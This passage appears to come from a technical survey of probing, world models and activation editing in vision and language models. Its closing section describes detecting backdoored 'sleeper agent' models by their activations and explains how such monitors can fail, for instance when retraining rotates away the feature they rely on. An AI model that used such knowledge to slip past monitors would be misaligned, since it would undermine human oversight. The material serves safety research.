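No further training is needed, and the only human input is the mark. Researchers use further annotations to score the result, and usually count a match as correct if it falls within a tenth of the object's or image's size from the annotated point.

*SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) separates three versions of the matching task, using annotated photographs of 100 kinds of object and animal. In the easiest version, any wheel is a correct match for a wheel. In the second, a front left wheel must be matched to another front left wheel. In the third, the match must be the corresponding wheel on a related kind of object, such as a bus.

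| Encoder | Right kind of part | Right copy of the part | Related category |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 43.8 | 30.6 | 23.9 |
| iBOT | 55.2 | 39.6 | 34.1 |
| DINOv3 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 49.4 |
| DINOv2 | 78.9 | 60.4 | 54.9 |

DINOv2 finds the right kind of part most of the time, but its accuracy falls by 18.5 points when it must also find the right copy of that part, such as the front left wheel rather than any wheel. Its features evidently distinguish different kinds of parts better than copies of the same part.

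ImageNet scores predict these matching results poorly. The base-sized versions of DINO and iBOT are within 1.5 points of each other on an ImageNet linear probe, but iBOT leads by 9 to 11 points on matching. This comparison is rough because encoder size also affects matching. iBOT may lead because its masking trains the patch tokens directly, while DINO's loss applies only to the class token. Dünkel and colleagues also found that matching accuracy predicts performance on segmentation, tracking and 3D tasks better than ImageNet classification does.

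A match can be right for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Two wheels are both dark discs, and if both cars face the same way, they are also in the same part of the picture. Position can mislead the comparison too. Suppose each token combines a content vector of length 1 with a position vector of length p, and that different contents and different positions are at right angles to each other. A wheel at the bottom left of the first photograph then has a cosine of

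Suppose each patch's feature is the sum of a content vector of length 1 and a position vector of length p, and that the vectors for different contents and positions are all orthogonal. A wheel at the bottom left of the first photograph then has a cosine similarity of 1 / (1 + p²) with a wheel somewhere else in the second photograph, and p² / (1 + p²) with a patch of grass at the bottom left.

If p is greater than 1, the grass outweighs the wheels. A linear probe could still separate wheels from grass perfectly, just as it could separate cats from dogs despite large differences in brightness.

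Real encoders have this problem in some layers. In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of eight self-supervised vision transformers, including DINOv3, with those of CLIP and a transformer trained on labels. They clustered the patch features from each layer, checked the clusters against 27 labelled classes of object and background, and also tested the features on matching. In both tests, an intermediate layer usually gave the best results, and accuracy dropped by the last layer.

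The drop seems to have different causes in different models. CLIP and the supervised transformer gradually lose fine detail in their deeper layers. In DINOv3, a strong position signal suddenly appears in the patch tokens of the last layers. With the large DINOv3, patches near the top and bottom of the picture often fell into clusters that matched "ceiling" and "floor", whatever they showed. Across all models and layers, a stronger position signal went with worse segmentation (correlation of −0.59).

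The last layer can also be the best one for matching. *Similarity-Aware Selective State-Space Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2025) compares the twelve layers of a DINOv2 encoder on another matching benchmark, SPair-71k. The last layer was the most accurate, at 43.1%, compared with 20.6% for the sixth. Combining the last five layers raised accuracy to 48.5%, so the earlier layers contributed something that the last one lacked.

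A linear probe on the last layer can miss a drop like DINOv3's, because the probe's accuracy hardly changes if position only becomes more prominent in the features. A good probe score on the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is suitable for matching.

### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists show infants two nearly identical scenes, one of which is physically impossible, and measure which one they look at for longer. A video model that predicts features can take a similar test. V-JEPA applies I-JEPA's training method to video, so it learns to predict the features of hidden parts of a clip. After training, researchers can give it the first few frames and let it predict the rest:

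surprise = ‖ p(f(frames so far)) − g(frames that follow) ‖₁

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor, g is the slowly updated encoder that supplied the targets in training, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. In one pair of videos, a ball rolls behind a screen. It comes out again in the first video but vanishes in the second. The model gets the pair right if its average error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

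In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues ran this test on three datasets without further training. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys (simple simulated scenes), 66% on GRASP (also simulated) and 62% on InfLevel-lab (real footage). It was the only model in the study that clearly beat untrained networks on all three. Untrained networks scored about 51% to 52% on IntPhys. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks overall.

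The 98% is strong evidence that V-JEPA learned something about how objects behave. The two videos in an IntPhys pair match almost pixel for pixel, and untrained networks score poorly, which rules out an easy cue in the images. Even a version trained on 128 hours of different video got more than 70% of the pairs right for every property in IntPhys.

Results on the other datasets varied much more. On GRASP, five smaller V-JEPA models averaged 98.1% on whether unsupported objects fall, compared with 58.4% for untrained networks. The V-JEPA models had no significant advantage over untrained networks on whether objects keep their colour, pass through each other or move when hit. On InfLevel-lab, they failed on gravity and solidity, but this is weak evidence against them. Those tests depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA can process only a few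 seconds at a time.

These scores also depended slightly on labels. For each property in GRASP and InfLevel-lab, Garrido and colleagues used the number of context frames that gave the highest accuracy, so those results are close to the best V-JEPA could do. V-JEPA did worse with one context length for all properties, though still better than chance. On IntPhys, they avoided the choice by taking the lowest error over all context lengths.

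Pairing the videos matters much more. On IntPhys's private test set, the largest V-JEPA got 0.28% of the object permanence pairs wrong. But when Garrido and colleagues ranked individual videos by average error, a possible video scored higher than an impossible one 38.3% of the time. Using each video's highest error reduced this to 19.2%, compared with 24% for people. The average error depends heavily on how complicated a scene is, and comparing matched videos cancels this out. Someone monitoring ordinary footage for strange events would have no matched video to compare it with.

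### Does the error measure physics?

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA's accuracy fell from 98.3% on the old benchmark to 53.75% on the new one. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, reached 57.5%, while people reached 96.4%. The model scores come from the best of several settings, so they are slightly inflated.

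More video or more child-like video doesn't seem to solve the problem. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of footage from cameras that young children wore on their heads. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of other video scored 54%, and one trained on more than a million hours scored 52%. In the examples that Su and colleagues plotted, the error rose and fell in almost the same way in the possible and impossible videos, so a little noise could decide which had the higher average error.

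A model with low accuracy on a hard benchmark may still have learned some physics, since camera movement and long gaps could easily obscure it. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) raises a more serious objection with a very simple scene. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops at that height or keeps falling. The model receives the frames before that point and predicts what follows. The table compares V-JEPA 2's average error for the two endings.

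| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Opening | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

The error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not there was something to stop it. One simple explanation is that the predictor forecasts that a moving ball will keep moving. When events with an error above a fixed threshold were classified as impossible, accuracy was 80.7% over openings and 27.1% over platforms. Tests with openings alone would therefore have suggested that V-JEPA 2 had learned that unsupported objects fall.

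This explanation doesn't easily account for V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys. That benchmark groups its videos into two pairs, and the ending that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other. A model that always had a higher error for the same ending would therefore get only half the pairs right. Hristov and colleagues also tested a different model on one family of simulated scenes, but their result shows that a model's error can look like knowledge of physics when a test lacks this control.

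In a separate experiment with V-JEPA 2, Hristov and colleagues removed the motion from videos by repeating a single frame. This raised the model's prediction error on average, even though an unchanging picture is easy to predict. Still pictures may be unusual for a model trained mostly on moving ones. Shifting the colours throughout a video lowered the error. The encoder processed the whole clip before the model made its prediction, so this wasn't a pure test of forecasting.

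They also trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2's features to tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2. Accuracy on new scenes was 57.9%, compared with 49.2% for a VideoMAE encoder and 50.0% for simple colour and motion statistics. A probe trained to identify which colour or brightness change had been applied to a video reached 97.7%. V-JEPA 2's features therefore contain some linearly accessible information about whether an event is possible, but the model's prediction error may not depend on it.

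Average error also does not show where in a video the surprise occurs. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches in which the possible and impossible versions differ and measured the error only there. For a V-JEPA model partway through training on another collection of children's videos, this changed the result for 43 of 150 pairs. That model was right less than half the time by either measure, so much of the disagreement could be noise.

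When tested on whether objects move along continuous paths, the model trained by Su and colleagues was about 80% accurate over the whole picture but 54% accurate in the marked patches, so most of its apparent success came from outside those patches. That success may still be genuine, because a transformer combines information across patches and an event can change the features of distant ones. A larger V-JEPA trained on internet videos was slightly more accurate on the same property in the marked patches, at 73% compared with 68% over the whole picture.

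### Planning towards a goal image

V-JEPA predicts what will happen next, but a robot needs to predict what will happen if it moves its arm to the left. An encoder trained on images or video alone has no input for actions. Planning systems therefore add a dynamics model, which learns from recordings of actions and their results:

predicted next features = p(recent features, recent actions)

The encoder stays frozen, and the training minimises the difference between the predicted features and those of the next recorded frame. To reach a goal, the system then works as follows:

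1. Encode the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. Draw many random sequences of actions, and predict the features that each would lead to.
3. Keep the sequences that end closest to the goal's features, draw new ones similar to them, and repeat this several times.
4. Carry out the first part of the best plan, take a new picture and start again.

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2's frozen patch tokens for planning in simulated environments. They trained the dynamics model on recorded actions from each environment, without rewards or expert demonstrations. They also tried encoders that give a single vector for the whole image. The table shows the percentage of 50 start and goal combinations in which each version reached the goal.

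| Features | Maze | Passing a wall | Moving an arm | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patch tokens | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| DINO class token | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's labels | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 |

All of these features were good enough for the maze. Pushing a block into place requires precise information about its position and orientation, and a single summary vector loses much of that. The ResNet-18 was trained to classify objects into a thousand categories, which was little help here. It is also a small, older network, so the comparison with the class token is better evidence about the effect of pooling.

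The dynamics model didn't generalise well to new objects. After training on four block shapes, DINO-WM reached the goal with unfamiliar shapes only 34% of the time, though this was about twice the success rate of the other systems. It succeeded 82% of the time when walls and doors were in new places. The frozen encoder can represent a new shape, but the dynamics model also has to predict how that shape will slide and turn.

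Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the same idea to real robot arms. They trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a dynamics model of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They call the combined system V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

The robot videos are called unlabelled because nothing in the training data states the task or whether the robot succeeded. But every frame comes with seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the changes in these numbers between frames are the actions. The dynamics model couldn't have learned from the video alone what the actions do.

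V-JEPA 2-AC controlled a robot arm using a single ordinary camera in two laboratories that were not in the training data. It brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target in all three of the reaching tests that Assran and colleagues plotted. With more help, it could also pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere. People supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position, and the system switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps.

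Both papers call their planning "zero-shot", meaning that the system was not trained on the particular goal. This is an advantage over training a new controller for each task. Unlike zero-shot classification, this planning doesn't require the system to assign objects to categories. The planner only reduces the distance between two sets of features, and objects' shapes, positions and colours all affect that distance.

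Changing an image's colours can raise prediction error more than giving the model the wrong action. Hristov and colleagues gave DINO-WM's dynamics model the reverse of the correct action in the block-pushing task, and its average prediction error rose by 0.003. Changing the colours in the resulting picture, without moving anything, raised the error by 0.050 over that test's own baseline. The model does use the action, but a planner that compares features could be sensitive to different lighting in the goal photograph.

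Success at planning is also weak evidence that a model's surprise is meaningful, as *No Gaussian Required* (2026) points out. To test surprise separately, the paper pairs recorded events with actions from other clips, or replaces the frames that followed with frames from elsewhere. Both changes greatly raised its models' prediction errors. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports a similar rise when objects suddenly jump to another place. These changes are much cruder than a ball passing through a platform, so the results show that the models track objects and actions, but not that they have learned that solid objects block each other.

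These systems need a picture as the goal because nothing connects their features to words. For V-JEPA 2-AC to follow the instruction "pick up the cup", someone would first have to photograph the cup in the robot's gripper, or a separate model would have to link the words to an image.

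## Whether a model uses what a probe can decode

An image encoder such as DINOv2 outputs features, and someone else trains a classifier to perform a task with them. A language model produces its own answers, so researchers can compare what a probe decodes from its activations with what the model does. A probe can decode information that has no effect on the model's answers. Suppose a model's last layer has two features, a and b, and the model answers "yes" whenever a is above zero. A linear probe can decode b perfectly, even though changing b never changes the answer. This happens because training on labels gives the probe a nonzero weight on b, while the model's output weight on b is zero.

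### Decoding a property the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for this mismatch in networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the networks on about 70,000 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. For comparison, they also trained the same networks on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They then tested whether a small non-linear probe could distinguish past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing gets 50%.

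| Network | Probe accuracy, mixed tenses | Probe accuracy, past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| Recurrent, average of all states | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense could have been useful. Most of that accuracy came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a different task. When the networks started with random word vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64% and still hardly differed between the two kinds of training.

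The automatic method that picked out past-tense sentences agreed with the probe's labels only 89% of the time, so its selection probably included some present-tense sentences. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, yet a probe detected it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, presumably because they had less spare capacity.

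These experiments show that a probe can decode a property even when using that property would not have helped the network in training. They don't measure which properties a particular model uses, because measuring that requires changing the model's activations.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT and measured how well it could still predict words:

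1. Run labelled text through BERT and store the 768 features of each word at the last layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as whether a word starts a phrase.
3. Delete the directions this classifier relies on from every feature vector.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always giving the commonest label.
5. Pass the reduced vectors to BERT's own output layer and check its word predictions.

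For a classifier with one weight vector w, step 3 replaces a feature vector h with

h − (h · w / |w|²) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), removing the component of h along w leaves (1, −1). The weighted sum of what remains, using w as the weights, is 0 for this h and every other. The procedure has to be repeated because other directions may still carry the same property.

Deleting many directions will harm a model whatever those directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's word accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

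| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
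| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information does not make BERT's predictions worse. Deleting the directions that encode the 12 part-of-speech tags lowers BERT's accuracy by about 28 points more than deleting random directions does, so its output layer evidently relies on something in those directions. The 87-point drop from deleting grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 directions, and deleting that many at random lowers accuracy nearly as much.

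BERT's input included the word it had to predict in this test, so it mostly needed to copy. With the word hidden, accuracy started at 57.7%. Deleting information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random deletions left it at 57.5% and 57.3%. Deleting phrase boundary information from BERT's middle layers had the most effect around layers 5 to 7. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers, and what a probe finds in the last layer may be mostly left over from that earlier use.

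Deleting part-of-speech information also caused the expected errors. With the word hidden, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, compared with 83.5% after a random deletion. Its accuracy on nouns fell less, from 42.9% to 34.3%. Where BERT had predicted "and" or "of", it now predicted "rotate" or "say".

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance to the model. The rank correlation was close to zero, but six properties are too few to establish a lack of correlation, and the number of deleted directions differed widely between properties. The result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses a property.

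Deletion can mislead by removing too much information or too little. It can remove too much because the classifier also picks up anything that correlates with the label. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

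Deletion can also remove too little, because the procedure finds only linear information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover them, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The layer must have kept the information in some other form. A model may therefore use a property even if deleting it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the model may also have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer.

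### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

Changing a property gives a sharper test than deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) contrasts the two. If a researcher changes "singular" to "plural" inside a model, grammar determines which verb forms should follow. In the board game Othello, such predictions are exact. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, so changing the colour of one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal.

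In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random legal Othello games. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

Non-linear probes could tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the error rate was always above 25%. To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations during a game:

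x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, α is a step size, and L is the probe's loss measured against a copy of the board with one square changed. The update keeps the probe's weights fixed and adjusts the activations until the probe's output matches the altered board. Othello-GPT then finished its computation and predicted a move.

Li and colleagues compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the altered board and counted the wrong and missing moves. The edits lowered the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game can reach. An edit that merely disturbed the model would be unlikely to produce the legal moves for the new board, so this is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal record of the board.

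Linear probes for black and white did much worse, which suggested that this record was non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes do far better when the Othello labels are "mine" and "yours", and also tested this with edits.

The two labellings differ only by a factor that depends on whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. If the features contain m and t separately, a linear probe can read m but can't multiply it by t, which is the same obstacle as in the earlier example of telling whether two inputs match. Players alternate in Othello, and the rule for legal moves depends only on which discs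 belong to the player about to move, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful than "black" and "white" to a model that predicts moves for both sides.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced the repeated gradient steps with a single addition. At each layer, they added a multiple of the linear probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Changing a disc's owner lowered the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the non-linear edits. Emptying a square lowered it from 2.73 to 0.02.

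Even in Othello-GPT, an accurate probe doesn't show where the model uses the information. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited the encoded board one layer at a time in a model of the same design. Edits to the middle layers changed the predicted moves, but edits to the last two of the eight layers had no effect, even though a linear probe was 99.5% accurate there. By those layers, the model has probably already worked out the moves and still encodes the board without using it. A model with only one layer also had a linearly decodable board and chose legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing its board didn't influence its choices, so it must have found the moves in some other way.

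The full-sized model may combine several methods. Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves, from about the middle of the game, in an earlier layer than the first where their probe got the whole board right. When few squares are empty, the model may need only part of the board. But late in the game, edits to its board representation still changed its moves correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors, so it was still using the board to some extent.

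### Probes against a model's own answers

Othello-GPT was trained on the task for which it needs the board, but a general language model may contain the information needed to answer a question and still answer wrongly. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, measured this gap with technical drawings written as text, with each line, circle or point given as a list of numbers. The task was to name the relation between two elements, using one of eight labels, including "parallel", "tangent", "concentric" and "no constraint".

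They averaged the activations over the text of each element, joined the two averages and trained a linear classifier on the result as the probe. To get the model's own answer, they gave it the same drawing and pair of elements and took the label to which it gave the highest probability as the next word. They scored both with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights all eight labels equally, so guessing scores about 0.125.

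Across eight models, the probes scored 0.683 to 0.725, while the models' own answers scored 0.028 to 0.344. Some models barely responded to the drawing; Mistral-7B, for example, answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. To correct for this bias, Liang and colleagues measured each model's preference for each label when the prompt had no content, and adjusted the scores for it. This raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, still at least 0.345 below the probes. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B, the only model they tried this on, from 0.089 to 0.138.

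The gap doesn't mean that the models had computed the relations but failed to output them. Probes on untrained copies of the networks scored 0.475 to 0.546. Much of the probe's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on pretraining. A non-linear classifier on the raw numbers, with no language model, reached about 0.70. The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from tens of thousands of labelled pairs how this dataset assigns its labels. Two lines can be parallel in a drawing even if the designer never added a "parallel" constraint, and a model given no examples has little chance of predicting which pairs the dataset labels as parallel.

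Light fine-tuning nearly closed the gap. Liang and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weight matrices fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each. They trained these corrections on 400 pairs, 50 per label, and trained new probes on the same pairs.

| Model | Probe, full training set | Probe, 400 pairs | Own answers | Own answers after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.691 | 0.611 | 0.089 | 0.637 |
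| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.627 | 0.141 | 0.680 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.129 | 0.699 |

The pretrained features make the relations easier to learn. Probes trained on the unchanged features of 400 pairs scored above 0.6, while classifiers trained on the raw numbers of the same pairs scored below 0.49. This is some evidence, though not proof, that the models already represented the relations and lacked only a connection from them to the right words.

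But as with the fine-tuning of MAE, a higher score doesn't prove this. LoRA changed weights throughout the network, so it could have taught the model to calculate the relations differently, or to move information from the two elements to the place where it produces its answer. Training only the output layer and freezing everything before it would test more directly whether only the output mapping was missing. Comparing the features before and after LoRA would also help.

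### Steering with directions from probes

If a probe has found a direction that a model uses, adding that direction to the activations, which is called steering, should change the model's answers. Steering worked in Othello-GPT, but it can fail even with a perfect probe, because the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes.

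Suppose the first of two features is s + n and the second is n, where s is +1 or −1 for the concept and n is unrelated noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers s exactly. But when the concept changes from −1 to +1, the features change by (2, 0), and the second one stays the same. Adding the probe's weight vector would also lower the second feature, which a real change in the concept never does. In general, the features change with the probe's output along

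Cov(h) w

where Cov(h) is the table of variances and covariances of the features. In this example it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), the correct direction.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) measured how far apart the two directions can be. The researchers had two language models answer questions step by step, then inserted activations from those steps, one at a time, into runs where the model had to answer immediately. Some of these activations led to the correct answer, and linear probes could distinguish them from the rest quite well. But the probes' weight vectors w had a median cosine with Cov(h) w of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Cov(h) w pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations.

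Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore steered the models with average activations. For each question, they took the average of the activations that had led to the correct answer, subtracted half the average of those that hadn't, and turned the model's last activation vector to point in the resulting direction. Mean accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% in one model and from 52% to 86% in the other. Averaging these directions over all the questions in a task removed the benefit, leaving accuracy at 46% and 50%.

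Getting the large gains required knowing the correct answers in advance, because each question's direction came from activations that had already produced its correct answer. On yes-or-no questions especially, some of roughly 200 activations would push the model towards the right answer by luck. The experiment shows that the model's answers depend strongly on its activations, but it doesn't show that a general direction for "solving the task" exists. The averaged directions test this more fairly, and they didn't help. However, they weren't the probes' own directions, so the probes' directions might still work.

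Steering also failed on the technical drawings. Liang and colleagues moved activations from the average for "no constraint" towards the average for "parallel". At the greatest strength they tried, at most 7% of answers changed to "parallel", no better than with random directions. Steering of this kind works well in other cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a direction computed from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. Adding or removing it can strongly change how often the model refuses. Steering has to be tested for each concept, and the survey warns that a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

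### When an edit misleads

An edit can also change a model's answers through a feature that has no effect on them for real text. Suppose a model adds ReLU(b − 10) to its score for "yes", where b is the feature's value. If b never exceeds 3 on real text, the added term is always zero there. If a researcher raises b to 15, the score rises by 5 and the answer may flip, but only because the edit turned on a part of the network that real text never activates. Larger edits make this more likely.

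Activation patching reduces the risk by borrowing values from a real input. If h is the model's activation vector for one sentence and g is its vector for another, patching along a probe direction w gives

h + ((g · w − h · w) / |w|²) w

The edited vector has the second sentence's value along w and is otherwise the same as the first sentence's vector. Both parts come from real text, but their combination may never occur on real text. To show what the model uses, patching must also measure the effect on the model's answers. Liang and colleagues corrupted one element of a drawing and then restored its original activations, which often restored the probe's original prediction. This shows that the probe depends on those activations, but not that the model's answers do.

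A convincing edit changes the model's answers in the specific way the concept predicts, and does so far more than a random edit of the same size. The Othello edits changed the answers as predicted, even on boards that legal play can't produce. The edits could have failed on those boards because they were unlike anything in training, so their success makes it more likely that the model applies a general rule to its internal board.

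### What a monitor needs

Causal evidence matters for claims about a model's own concepts, such as "BERT uses phrase boundaries to predict words". It isn't necessary for a monitor that warns when a model is about to misbehave. The monitor can rely on information that the model never uses, provided that information reliably accompanies the misbehaviour.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes such a monitor for "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. To build the detector, researchers compared activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" with those for the same question followed by "no":

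u = average of h over the "yes" examples − average of h over the "no" examples

They then scored new prompts by h · u. The examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the scores separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The way these models were made may have helped the detector, since the trigger changed their activations so much that many different directions could detect it. Bad behaviour that arises by itself in training might change the activations much less.

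A high AUROC also isn't enough to make a monitor practical. Suppose a detector catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and that one prompt in 10,000 is triggered. Out of a million prompts, it will catch 99 of the 100 triggered ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A monitor therefore needs a threshold suited to how rare the behaviour is. It also needs to be tested on the kind of data it will be used on, because the harmfulness probes that failed on new collections of prompts had been almost perfect on held-out prompts from their original sources.

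These tests need repeating whenever the model changes. If a feature accompanies a behaviour but the model doesn't use it to produce that behaviour, further training could remove or rotate the feature and leave the behaviour unchanged. The monitor would then miss the behaviour with no sign of a fault. A feature that the model needs for the behaviour is probably harder to lose this way, so causal evidence can make a monitor more trustworthy, even though the monitor can work without it.
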